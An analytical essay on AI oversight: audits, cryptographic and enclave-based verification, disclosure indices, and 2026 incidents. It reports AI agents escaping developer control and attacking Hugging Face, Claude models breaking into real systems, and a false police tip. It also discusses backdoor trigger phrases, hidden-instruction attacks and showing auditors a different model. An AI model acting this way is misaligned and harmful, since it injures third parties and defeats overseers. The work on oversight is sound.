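Once the yearly audits begin in Illinois, a large developer must let its auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything it has redacted. The audit covers the section of the law that contains the redaction rules, so the auditor should also check whether the redactions were justified.

To protect its secrets, a developer can require the auditor to read documents at the developer's offices and ban note-taking or copying. These limits would reduce leaks but could make the audit worse. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare the results of a hundred tests or to defend a critical finding months later.

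The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois law gives state officials access to the redacted report only. It also exempts any unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the state to obtain some, but the law does not explain how. If the auditor found a serious weakness and the developer redacted the details, the state might know less than the auditor about what to do.

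Few organisations can audit a frontier model, so the same auditor may work for several competing developers. An auditor that has seen several developers' tests can tell whether a supposedly secret method is common practice. But it would also know which developer had the best method, and would find it hard to ignore this when advising the others. The law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not bar the auditor from working for the developer's rivals.

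### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The Illinois law forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the following year.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this is a serious weakness. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors working under the usual system reported 7 percent of factories as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did.

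For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other engineers repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke a second time is also much easier than judging whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Even so, Illinois could copy the basic arrangement by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. The state already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

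### Federal proposals and government evaluators

Merken and Scarcella describe two proposals in Congress that would give the federal government more information. One bill would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It could cover many of the near misses that the states' definitions leave out.

The other proposal, in the Senate, would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm. The Secretary could perhaps ask for the full text of a redacted safety report, but the developer would still be the one that ran the tests and wrote the report.

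Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misrepresented the safety of its systems, which might include claiming an audit that never took place.

Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies could watch a model's behaviour before any report was written, instead of relying on the developer's summary. But they would also see unreleased products, training methods and other secrets that have little to do with safety. Congress could limit this by giving evaluators access to models and safety tests but not to business plans, and by requiring a judge or senior official to approve exceptions.

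### Leaks, capture and public trust

Governments that collect sensitive reports also attract hackers. In January 2024, intruders broke into an online tool run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied the files but warned the plants that the intruders might have seen them. A collection of reports on dangerous AI models would tempt hackers at least as much. Regulators can reduce the damage from a breach by asking for summaries and leaving the most dangerous details with the developer, as the states do for internal risks, but they then depend more on the developer's honesty.

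Inspectors may also grow too close to the companies they oversee, a problem economists call regulatory capture. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants to seven years at one site. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are only a few frontier developers and they can pay far more than the government.

AI policy is a small field. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives developers' reports. This does not discredit the report, but a regulator that hires from such a small group will often have to ask its staff to judge former colleagues or possible future employers. A waiting period before inspectors could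 join a company they had inspected would help, though it might also discourage good candidates.

Employees can report unjustified redactions that the regulator has missed. Illinois protects employees who handle safety incidents if they tell the state that a developer has broken the law, and an unjustified redaction would be a violation. They may have read the full text and know exactly what the developer removed. However, the state also exempts their reports from public-records requests, so the public would still depend on officials to act.

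The public will mostly see yearly summaries with the developers' names removed. If California's first summary records no critical safety incidents, readers will not know whether nothing went wrong, developers failed to report incidents, or the narrow definition excluded them. Regulators could give people more reason to trust them by publishing figures such as how many redactions they examined and rejected, and how long each dispute took. Those figures would reveal nothing useful to competitors, but SB 53 does not require California to collect them.

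## Proving a claim about an AI system without revealing its secrets

Auditors and regulators can leak the secrets firms show them, and the public has to take their word for what they found. A firm can avoid both problems for some claims by using cryptography or special hardware to prove them without showing anyone the information behind them. For example, the pump manufacturer could prove that its purchasing agent applied the same rule to every supplier without revealing the $50 price limit in that rule.

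### Sealing a decision rule before the bids arrive

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposed that companies and public agencies use commitments to show that they had not changed a decision rule to help or harm a particular person. The method relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work out an unknown file from its hash alone.

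Suppose the manufacturer wants quotes for motor controllers. Its agent will reject any quote above $50, add $1 to the price for each late delivery among a supplier's last 20, and choose the lowest total. The manufacturer could commit to this rule as follows:

1. On Monday, it writes the rule in a file and adds a long random number, called the opening key.
2. It computes the hash of the file and sends it to every supplier.
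3. The suppliers send their quotes by Friday, and the agent applies the rule.
4. If a supplier complains, the manufacturer gives an auditor the file. The auditor computes the hash again and checks that it matches Monday's.

The opening key stops suppliers from guessing the limit. Without it, a supplier that knew the rule's wording could compute a hash for every limit from $40 to $60. There are only 2,001 possibilities, even counting in cents, and one of them would match.

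Suppose supplier A quotes $46 but has delivered late three times, so a $3 penalty raises its total to $49. Supplier B, which has never been late, wins with a quote of $48. A might suspect that the manufacturer invented the penalty after seeing the quotes. The auditor can confirm that the penalty was already in Monday's file without telling A the price limit or B's quote.

A dishonest manufacturer could send ten hashes for ten different rules and later open the most convenient one, so suppliers should accept only one hash per order. The manufacturer could also seal a meaningless file or claim to have lost the opening key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could punish a firm that fails to open its commitment and assume the worst about the contents, much as Grossman's buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty.

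Committing to a rule is harder when a language model makes the choice, because models usually generate text partly at random. If the agent chooses B in 10 percent of runs, a manufacturer that prefers B can run it 20 times and show the auditor only a run that produced B. The chance of getting at least one such run is 88 percent.

The usual remedy is to calculate all the random choices from one starting number, called a seed, so that an auditor can repeat them. The manufacturer could commit to a number and combine it with numbers from the suppliers to make the seed. Nobody could then control the result, as long as nobody chose a number after seeing all the others. The manufacturer would also have to commit to the model's weights and instructions, because changing either could change the winner.

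### Proving a result without opening the envelope

An auditor who opens a commitment sees the whole rule. A zero-knowledge proof lets the manufacturer prove a statement about the rule without revealing the rule, even to the auditor.

A simple game shows how this is possible. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to her again. Anna can always tell whether he swapped them if the colours differ, but otherwise she has to guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers Ben should believe her, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

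Proofs about computer programs also rely on unpredictable questions. The prover, here the manufacturer, writes every step of the calculation as numbers that must satisfy certain equations, and commits to them. It then encodes the numbers as polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points, so a single wrong step changes the value almost everywhere. If *d* is a million and the checker picks one of about 2¹²⁴ points at random, a false polynomial has less than a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of matching the correct one at that point. In practice, a hash function picks the points, so the prover can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. The prover also mixes in random numbers to hide the real ones.

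In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the manufacturer would publish one commitment to the rule, one to the quotes and delivery records, and one to the decision. It would then prove that applying the rule to those records gives that decision. Supplier A would see the three commitments and the proof, and learn that Monday's rule did reject it. The rule involves only a few additions and comparisons, so the proof would take little computation. The manufacturer could also prove facts about the rule itself, such as that it ignores a supplier's nationality.

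Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, applied the idea to governments that access encrypted data under secret rules. They designed a system that lets the public check that secret records comply with those rules. The system also prevents officials from backdating records, a protection that would also be useful for an agent's activity log.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

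A language model performs billions of operations for each token, so proofs about its answers require a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that produces such proofs. The company running a model publishes a commitment to the weights, and can then prove that the committed model produced a particular reply. A user sees the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but learns nothing about the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists several possible uses, including letting regulators check that a company serves only approved models and letting laboratories detect tampering with their own servers.

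These proofs have become much faster. The table compares FlashProve with an earlier system cited in *DiFR* (2025), a trial on a larger model in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), and a system from the company MoonMath.ai described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cited in *DiFR* | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 1 token | 2,646 seconds | Yes |
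| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of the calculation, for at most 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds | No |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, in Razzaq | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 221 to 226 seconds | Yes |

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. This is nearly 300,000 times as fast as the system in the first row, although the two ran under different conditions. A user can check one of its proofs in about 17 seconds without an AI chip, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg's system is designed for open models. If a company used it with secret weights, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

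FlashProve is still far from practical for frontier models. Meta released Maverick in April 2025, and the leading models are now much more capable. Each proof covers at most 1,024 tokens, about 750 words, which might be enough for a supplier's email but not for the contracts and stock records that the purchasing agent reads. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of the reply, and it does not check the random sampling used to choose words.

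Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the answer. A company that served customers with 100 chips would need about 7,200 more to prove every reply. It could instead commit to all its replies and let a regulator pick one in every thousand for proof, which would add about 7 percent to its chip time. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of replies, 500 randomly chosen proofs would have a 99.3 percent chance of exposing it.

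FlashProve and Solberg's system also require a modified model. AI chips normally round their results, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a chip is handling. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so each system converts the model to whole numbers. Solberg found that the converted Qwen model preferred the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. For FlashProve's version of Maverick, the figure was between 90 and 94 percent. A company would have to serve the converted model to its customers, because it could not prove replies from the original.

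*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking a random sample of the original model's calculations and allowing for rounding. But under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 percent would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far Song has produced full proofs mainly for small models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters, whose proof took 450 seconds.

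*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by accepting less certainty. The company commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The user then picks a random path from the answer back to the prompt and checks the arithmetic along it. This check can detect the use of a substantially different model but may miss a subtle change, and it reveals some of the intermediate numbers.

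Researchers are also working on proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for 512-token tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters. A developer proving what was in its training data, perhaps to satisfy a law like California's AB 2013, would have to cover trillions of tokens.

### A secret test of a secret model

An evaluator often wants to keep its test questions from a developer, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights from the evaluator. They can run the test in an enclave, or trusted execution environment, without either side seeing the other's secret. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose encrypted memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read.

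Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The hardware signs an attestation, which is a statement containing the hash of that software and a new encryption key.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and the hash. The developer then encrypts the model with the new key, and the evaluator encrypts the test.
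4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The developer could later run the same model for customers in another enclave. Each reply would come with a signed statement that the model's hash matched the one in the log, so customers would know they were using the model that had received the score.

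Limiting what leaves the enclave protects the weights from a dishonest evaluator, who might write a test that hides pieces of them in the score. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry just under 10 bits. The prototype's weights totaled about 32 billion bits, so an evaluator would need more than three billion tests to extract them this way.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, using enclaves that Amazon rents out. The model processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. At those speeds, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take seven and a half hours instead of four minutes. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the AI chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, while using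 an ordinary processor instead of the AI chip raised it about 22-fold.

Newer AI chips have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that using them could reduce the cost to about five times that of running a model without an enclave, which would make this method much cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof. But a frontier model needs many chips working together, and the researchers noted in 2025 that the technology did not yet support this.

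Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the full version 58.9 percent. A developer that tested a compressed model and sold the full one would be publishing a score for a slightly different product. The compressed model might also be less capable of something dangerous than the full one.

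Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in this case was Amazon. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, including by measuring side effects of a calculation or by giving a processor false information about where its memory is. The evaluator could repeat the test on hardware from three companies, so that outsiders would need to trust only one of them. But the developer would then have to put its model in all three enclaves, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

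### What auditors can find through an interface

A developer can also let an auditor use a model through an interface the developer controls, an arrangement known as structured access. The auditor sends requests and the developer's computers return the results, so the weights never leave the developer's premises. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access.

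| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might uncover in the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | The agent obeys instructions hidden in a quote |
| White-box | Examine the weights and internal calculations, and retrain a copy | A secret phrase makes the agent favour one supplier |
| Outside-the-box | Read about the training methods, the data and the developer's own tests | The vendor knew about a fault and sold the agent anyway |

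A black-box test would probably miss the secret phrase. If the phrase has three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried 100 a second would need more than 300 years to test them all. An auditor with white-box access could calculate which changes to a quote would most affect the agent's choice, and might find the phrase much sooner. Retraining a copy of the model can also show whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer trained it not to use.

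Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum, because it shows how the actual system behaves while revealing less than any other kind of access to the model. They warn that overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position. Treating black-box access as a minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that it is not enough for a rigorous audit. Such access may well be enough to check whether the purchasing agent stays within its budget, yet be a poor way to rule out hidden behaviour in a frontier model.

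Even an interface can reveal some of a model's weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using the probabilities that OpenAI's public interface returned with its answers. A developer can restrict the number of requests or round the results to make this harder, but rounding may hide the pattern an auditor is looking for.

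The auditor has to trust the developer to connect the interface to the right model. The developer can also read the auditor's questions and train its next model to answer them well. An enclave could prevent both problems if it ran the auditor's tools beside the model and released only the findings.

### What a valid proof can leave out

A proof is only as useful as the claim it supports. The 51.4 percent score in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment does not show whether the model would obey instructions hidden in a supplier's email. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that a program can match its specification perfectly even if the specification is unlawful. Somebody still has to decide what to test, and a developer that decides alone will probably choose a test it can pass.

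The model that passed the test may also differ from the one that customers use. Anchuri and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its customers a biased one. An enclave or a proof can rule this out only if it covers the model both during the test and in everyday use. Even then, the purchasing agent's vendor could change the tools or memory around the model unless it had also committed to those.

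False inputs are a harder problem. Suppose the manufacturer's records show three late deliveries by a supplier, but the manufacturer caused one of them. It could prove that its agent applied the right rule to those records, and the supplier would still have lost unfairly. Song's system also does not verify that the information a model receives from outside tools is true. The manufacturer could reduce the problem by having the delivery company sign a record of each delivery, so that neither the manufacturer nor the supplier could alter it later.

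A firm can also leave things out. The manufacturer might prove that every entry in its agent's log is genuine but omit the telephone call in which an employee told one supplier what to bid.

Finally, the software that checks a proof may contain mistakes. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's design with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

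### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Who sees the secret | What outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Almost nothing | Nobody, until the firm opens it for someone | That the firm will open it, and has sealed only one version |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Small for a simple rule; about 72 times the chip time of the answer with FlashProve | Nobody | The mathematics and the checking software |
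| Enclave | About 48 times the cost of an ordinary AI chip in the prototype; perhaps five times with newer AI chips | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | The hardware maker and the software in the enclave |
| Black-box interface | Ordinary running costs and the auditor's time | The auditor sees only outputs | The auditor, and the developer's choice of model |
| White-box interface | More engineering and more of the auditor's time | The auditor sees parts of the model's workings | The auditor, and the developer's choice of model |

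The pump manufacturer could make a commitment for every order and open it only in a dispute. If it wanted to hide the price limit even from an auditor, a zero-knowledge proof would be practical as long as the rule was simple. If a language model chose the supplier, an enclave would be more realistic, because the agent reads far more text than FlashProve can handle.

A frontier developer also has to consider what happens if a method fails. A flaw in an enclave could expose weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the developer could not make them secret again. A mistake in FlashProve's checking software would be more likely to make it accept a false claim than to expose the weights. The developer could fix the mistake and prove the claim again if it had kept its records and the claim was true.

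## What developers disclose in practice and whether disclosure changes behaviour

Developers of AI agents make few public claims about safety, so there is often nothing for a cryptographic proof to confirm. Researchers who counted what developers publish found large gaps. It is less clear why the gaps exist, or whether filling them would make agents behave better.

### What the AI Agent Index found

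Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents in their index, or 1,350 entries. Seven researchers searched documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations for information public by the end of 2025, but did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 percent replied, and 4 of the 30 made substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 17 percent of all entries and 56 percent (135 of 240) of the entries about safety. The gaps were largest for the platforms on which businesses build their own agents, where 66 percent of the safety entries were empty. The pump manufacturer might well buy its purchasing agent from a vendor that uses one of these platforms.

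| What the researchers looked for | What they found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 had no documented practice |
| A stable way for websites to recognise the agent | 7 published one |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 had one |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 disclosed none |
| Tests by outsiders | 23 had no information |
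| Scores on tests of capability | 9 reported some |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All come from companies that also train the underlying models. Six agents sent websites a user-agent string like Chrome's, which made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

One of the eight safety entries, which records known security incidents, makes the results look slightly worse than they are, because an agent with no known incidents seems to count as having no information. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported concerns for only eight agents. If the other 22 all count as blanks, leaving out this entry lowers the share of missing safety information only from 56 to 54 percent.

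The business platforms mostly relied on their customers to tell people that an AI was acting. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has placed that duty on providers. The index describes the market just before this change, so repeating it would be a good way to test whether the law had any effect.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models, from the sources of training data to the effects on society. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest.

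The 2024 average of 58 and the 2025 average of about 40 are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed the list of indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. They also raised the standard for several indicators, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2024 average may also have been unusually high. That year the researchers asked every company to submit a report, and companies responded by publishing new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, six companies did not submit reports, so the researchers wrote those reports themselves.

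Even so, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta did not release a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Six companies lost a combined 93 points in a year, and Meta and the French developer Mistral accounted for 66 of them. New indicators probably explain only part of such large drops.

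The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the theory of unravelling, since a corporate buyer is more likely than a consumer to notice that information is missing. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But it is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same, because rivals have more reason to copy the most capable models.

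Companies were most secretive about their training data and compute, how people use their models, and what effects the models have. The theory of proprietary costs would predict secrecy about data and compute. It is less clear why ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main information about environmental impact. Energy use can reveal training compute, as Meta's chip hours showed, but a rival would learn very little from a rounded yearly total for the whole company.

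### What an index cannot measure

Suppose three vendors sell purchasing agents. Vendor A reports that its agent obeyed hidden instructions in 30 percent of tests. Vendor B ran the same tests, found a rate of 1 percent and published nothing. Vendor C never tested its agent. A transparency index would give A credit for disclosure and treat B and C alike, so a buyer who chose the vendor with the highest score would get an agent that is easier to fool than B's.

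An index also does not establish whether a published result is true. Staufer and colleagues relied on what developers wrote, and they could have missed information in languages other than English and Mandarin. They recorded "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. "None found" could mean that the developer had never done the test, had hidden the result or had put it on a page that the researchers missed.

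The scores also don't reflect how much each piece of information matters. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, describing a scheme that pays people to report faults earns as many points as disclosing how much computation went into the model. A company that cares about its ranking can therefore start with whatever is easiest to publish.

The agent index covers only general-purpose products that anyone can buy. It would leave out an agent sold only to handle purchasing, as well as everything that developers run only inside their own companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers could describe these internal systems partly in system cards and partly in private reports to governments. An index built on public documents would include only what appears in the system cards.

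### What vendors tell public agencies

The best evidence on why vendors omit information comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about their products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who had written or used them.

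Vendors explained what their products were for fairly well but were much worse at showing that they worked. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a number without the detail needed to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used public data. On training data, 22 of the 39 FactSheets received the lowest possible score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods".

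Competition was one reason. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms, and vendors assumed that competitors could get the rest through public-records requests. One vendor told the researchers that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without legal departments were particularly worried.

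This is a good argument for letting agencies receive some answers in confidence. It explains the missing test results much less well, because a rival learns little from an accuracy figure without the method behind it. Some vendors may have had poor results, and others may have had none. Many also saw the form as an advertisement, since the coalition's public register may be the first place a city hears of them. Asked about performance on one FactSheet, the vendor claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which might interest a buyer but does not cover mistakes in the reports.

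Some vendors could not have answered because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. The vendor of the pump manufacturer's agent would have the same difficulty in the United States, where it has no legal right to this information.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet is more useful for starting a conversation than for judging a product. One city official described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The conclusion seems right for a buyer who can ask more questions before signing a contract, but a supplier or a member of the public usually gets only the document. The study is also small, and vendors that join such a coalition may be more willing to disclose than those that don't.

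### Early evidence on compliance

Large developers have published at least some of what the new laws require. Anthropic released its framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among other risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law produces only "disclosure of intent". A framework describes what a developer plans to do, so readers need other evidence to tell whether the developer did it.

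Readers also have trouble finding out when the plan changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. In one version, Google DeepMind set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, for example by doubling its pace. A later version dropped the example of doubling. In the announcement, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels but did not mention that it had removed the number.

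Zhu examined eight revisions for which the developer had published some explanation, and found 392 material changes. Developers clearly identified 36 percent of these changes, mentioned the general subject of another 34 percent without saying what had changed, and gave no indication of the remaining 30 percent. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

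SB 53's duty to justify material changes does not seem to have helped so far. Developers did not clearly identify 60 percent of changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67 percent in those made after. With only three revisions before and five after, the difference could easily be chance. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions Zhu examined, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, which does not define a material modification.

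These figures depend on judgment. Claude models did much of the classification, which could introduce bias because the study includes Anthropic, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The models' ratings often differed on whether an explanation was clear or partial. They were much more consistent on which changes developers had not mentioned at all, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure, which also includes partly explained changes.

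As a remedy, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would give rivals almost no advantage, because developers have already published both versions and rivals can compare them. Anthropic has issued marked-up copies showing every edit for five of the seven revisions of its main safety policy, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its SB 53 framework, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes to that document.

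Weak penalties may discourage compliance with other laws. California would probably enforce AB 2013, its law on training data, through its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer might rationally risk that penalty if describing its data would expose it to a much larger copyright claim. However, California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total penalty can be large.

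Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that employees can sue under SB 53 if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a problem. Once an employee has made an initial case, the developer has to disprove it. Suppliers and customers cannot sue under the act.

### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it found out that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. This account comes from the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. If it is accurate, no reporting deadline could have made OpenAI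 warn anyone before Hugging Face contacted it, because OpenAI did not yet know that it had lost control.

California began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, described this allegation as an accusation of stonewalling.

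According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state obtained this figure through an investigation rather than from OpenAI's own publications. The figure is hard to interpret, since an agent that opens one forbidden web page and an agent that attacks a hospital could both count. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, for example if the messages described weaknesses that other companies had not yet fixed.

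The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, although the unfair competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face attack supports their point.

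Anthropic disclosed more on its own initiative. Between July 30 and September 9, it reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report these cases. British government testers reported a separate case, which suggests that a developer's own account may be incomplete even when it is candid.

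News of an incident can be slow to reach the people affected. In a smaller case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the case publicly on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

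The state incident laws do not cover a false tip to the police that injures nobody. Even if California's 15-day deadline had applied, it would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. Otherwise, a developer that monitors its agents carelessly will have less to report than one that monitors them well. An agent identifier attached to the tip could also have let the police know whom to call, without revealing anything about how Claude works.

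### What restaurant grades can teach

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after these incidents. The incidents alone may have prompted the suspension, so it is unclear whether disclosure played a part. To find out whether disclosure changes conduct, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The best-known attempt to do this is a study of restaurants.

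For years, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were a standard example of disclosure that worked. In January 1998, the county began giving restaurants grades to display in their windows, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. They also found that customers' moves to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement, so restaurants must have become cleaner.

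Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using more data, they showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. If an outbreak raises monthly admissions from 100 to 125, the return to normal is a 20 percent fall, even without grading. They also found the same apparent benefit in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

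The re-analysis removes the main evidence that grades prevented illness, but it does not prove that grades are useless, since they may have made kitchens somewhat cleaner.

A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. An unusual number of break-ins by agents were reported in the summer of 2026. If fewer are reported in 2027, supporters of the new laws may attribute the drop to those laws, although developers would have repaired their test environments anyway. The opposite mistake is also possible, because better reporting can make incidents seem more common while they are becoming rarer.

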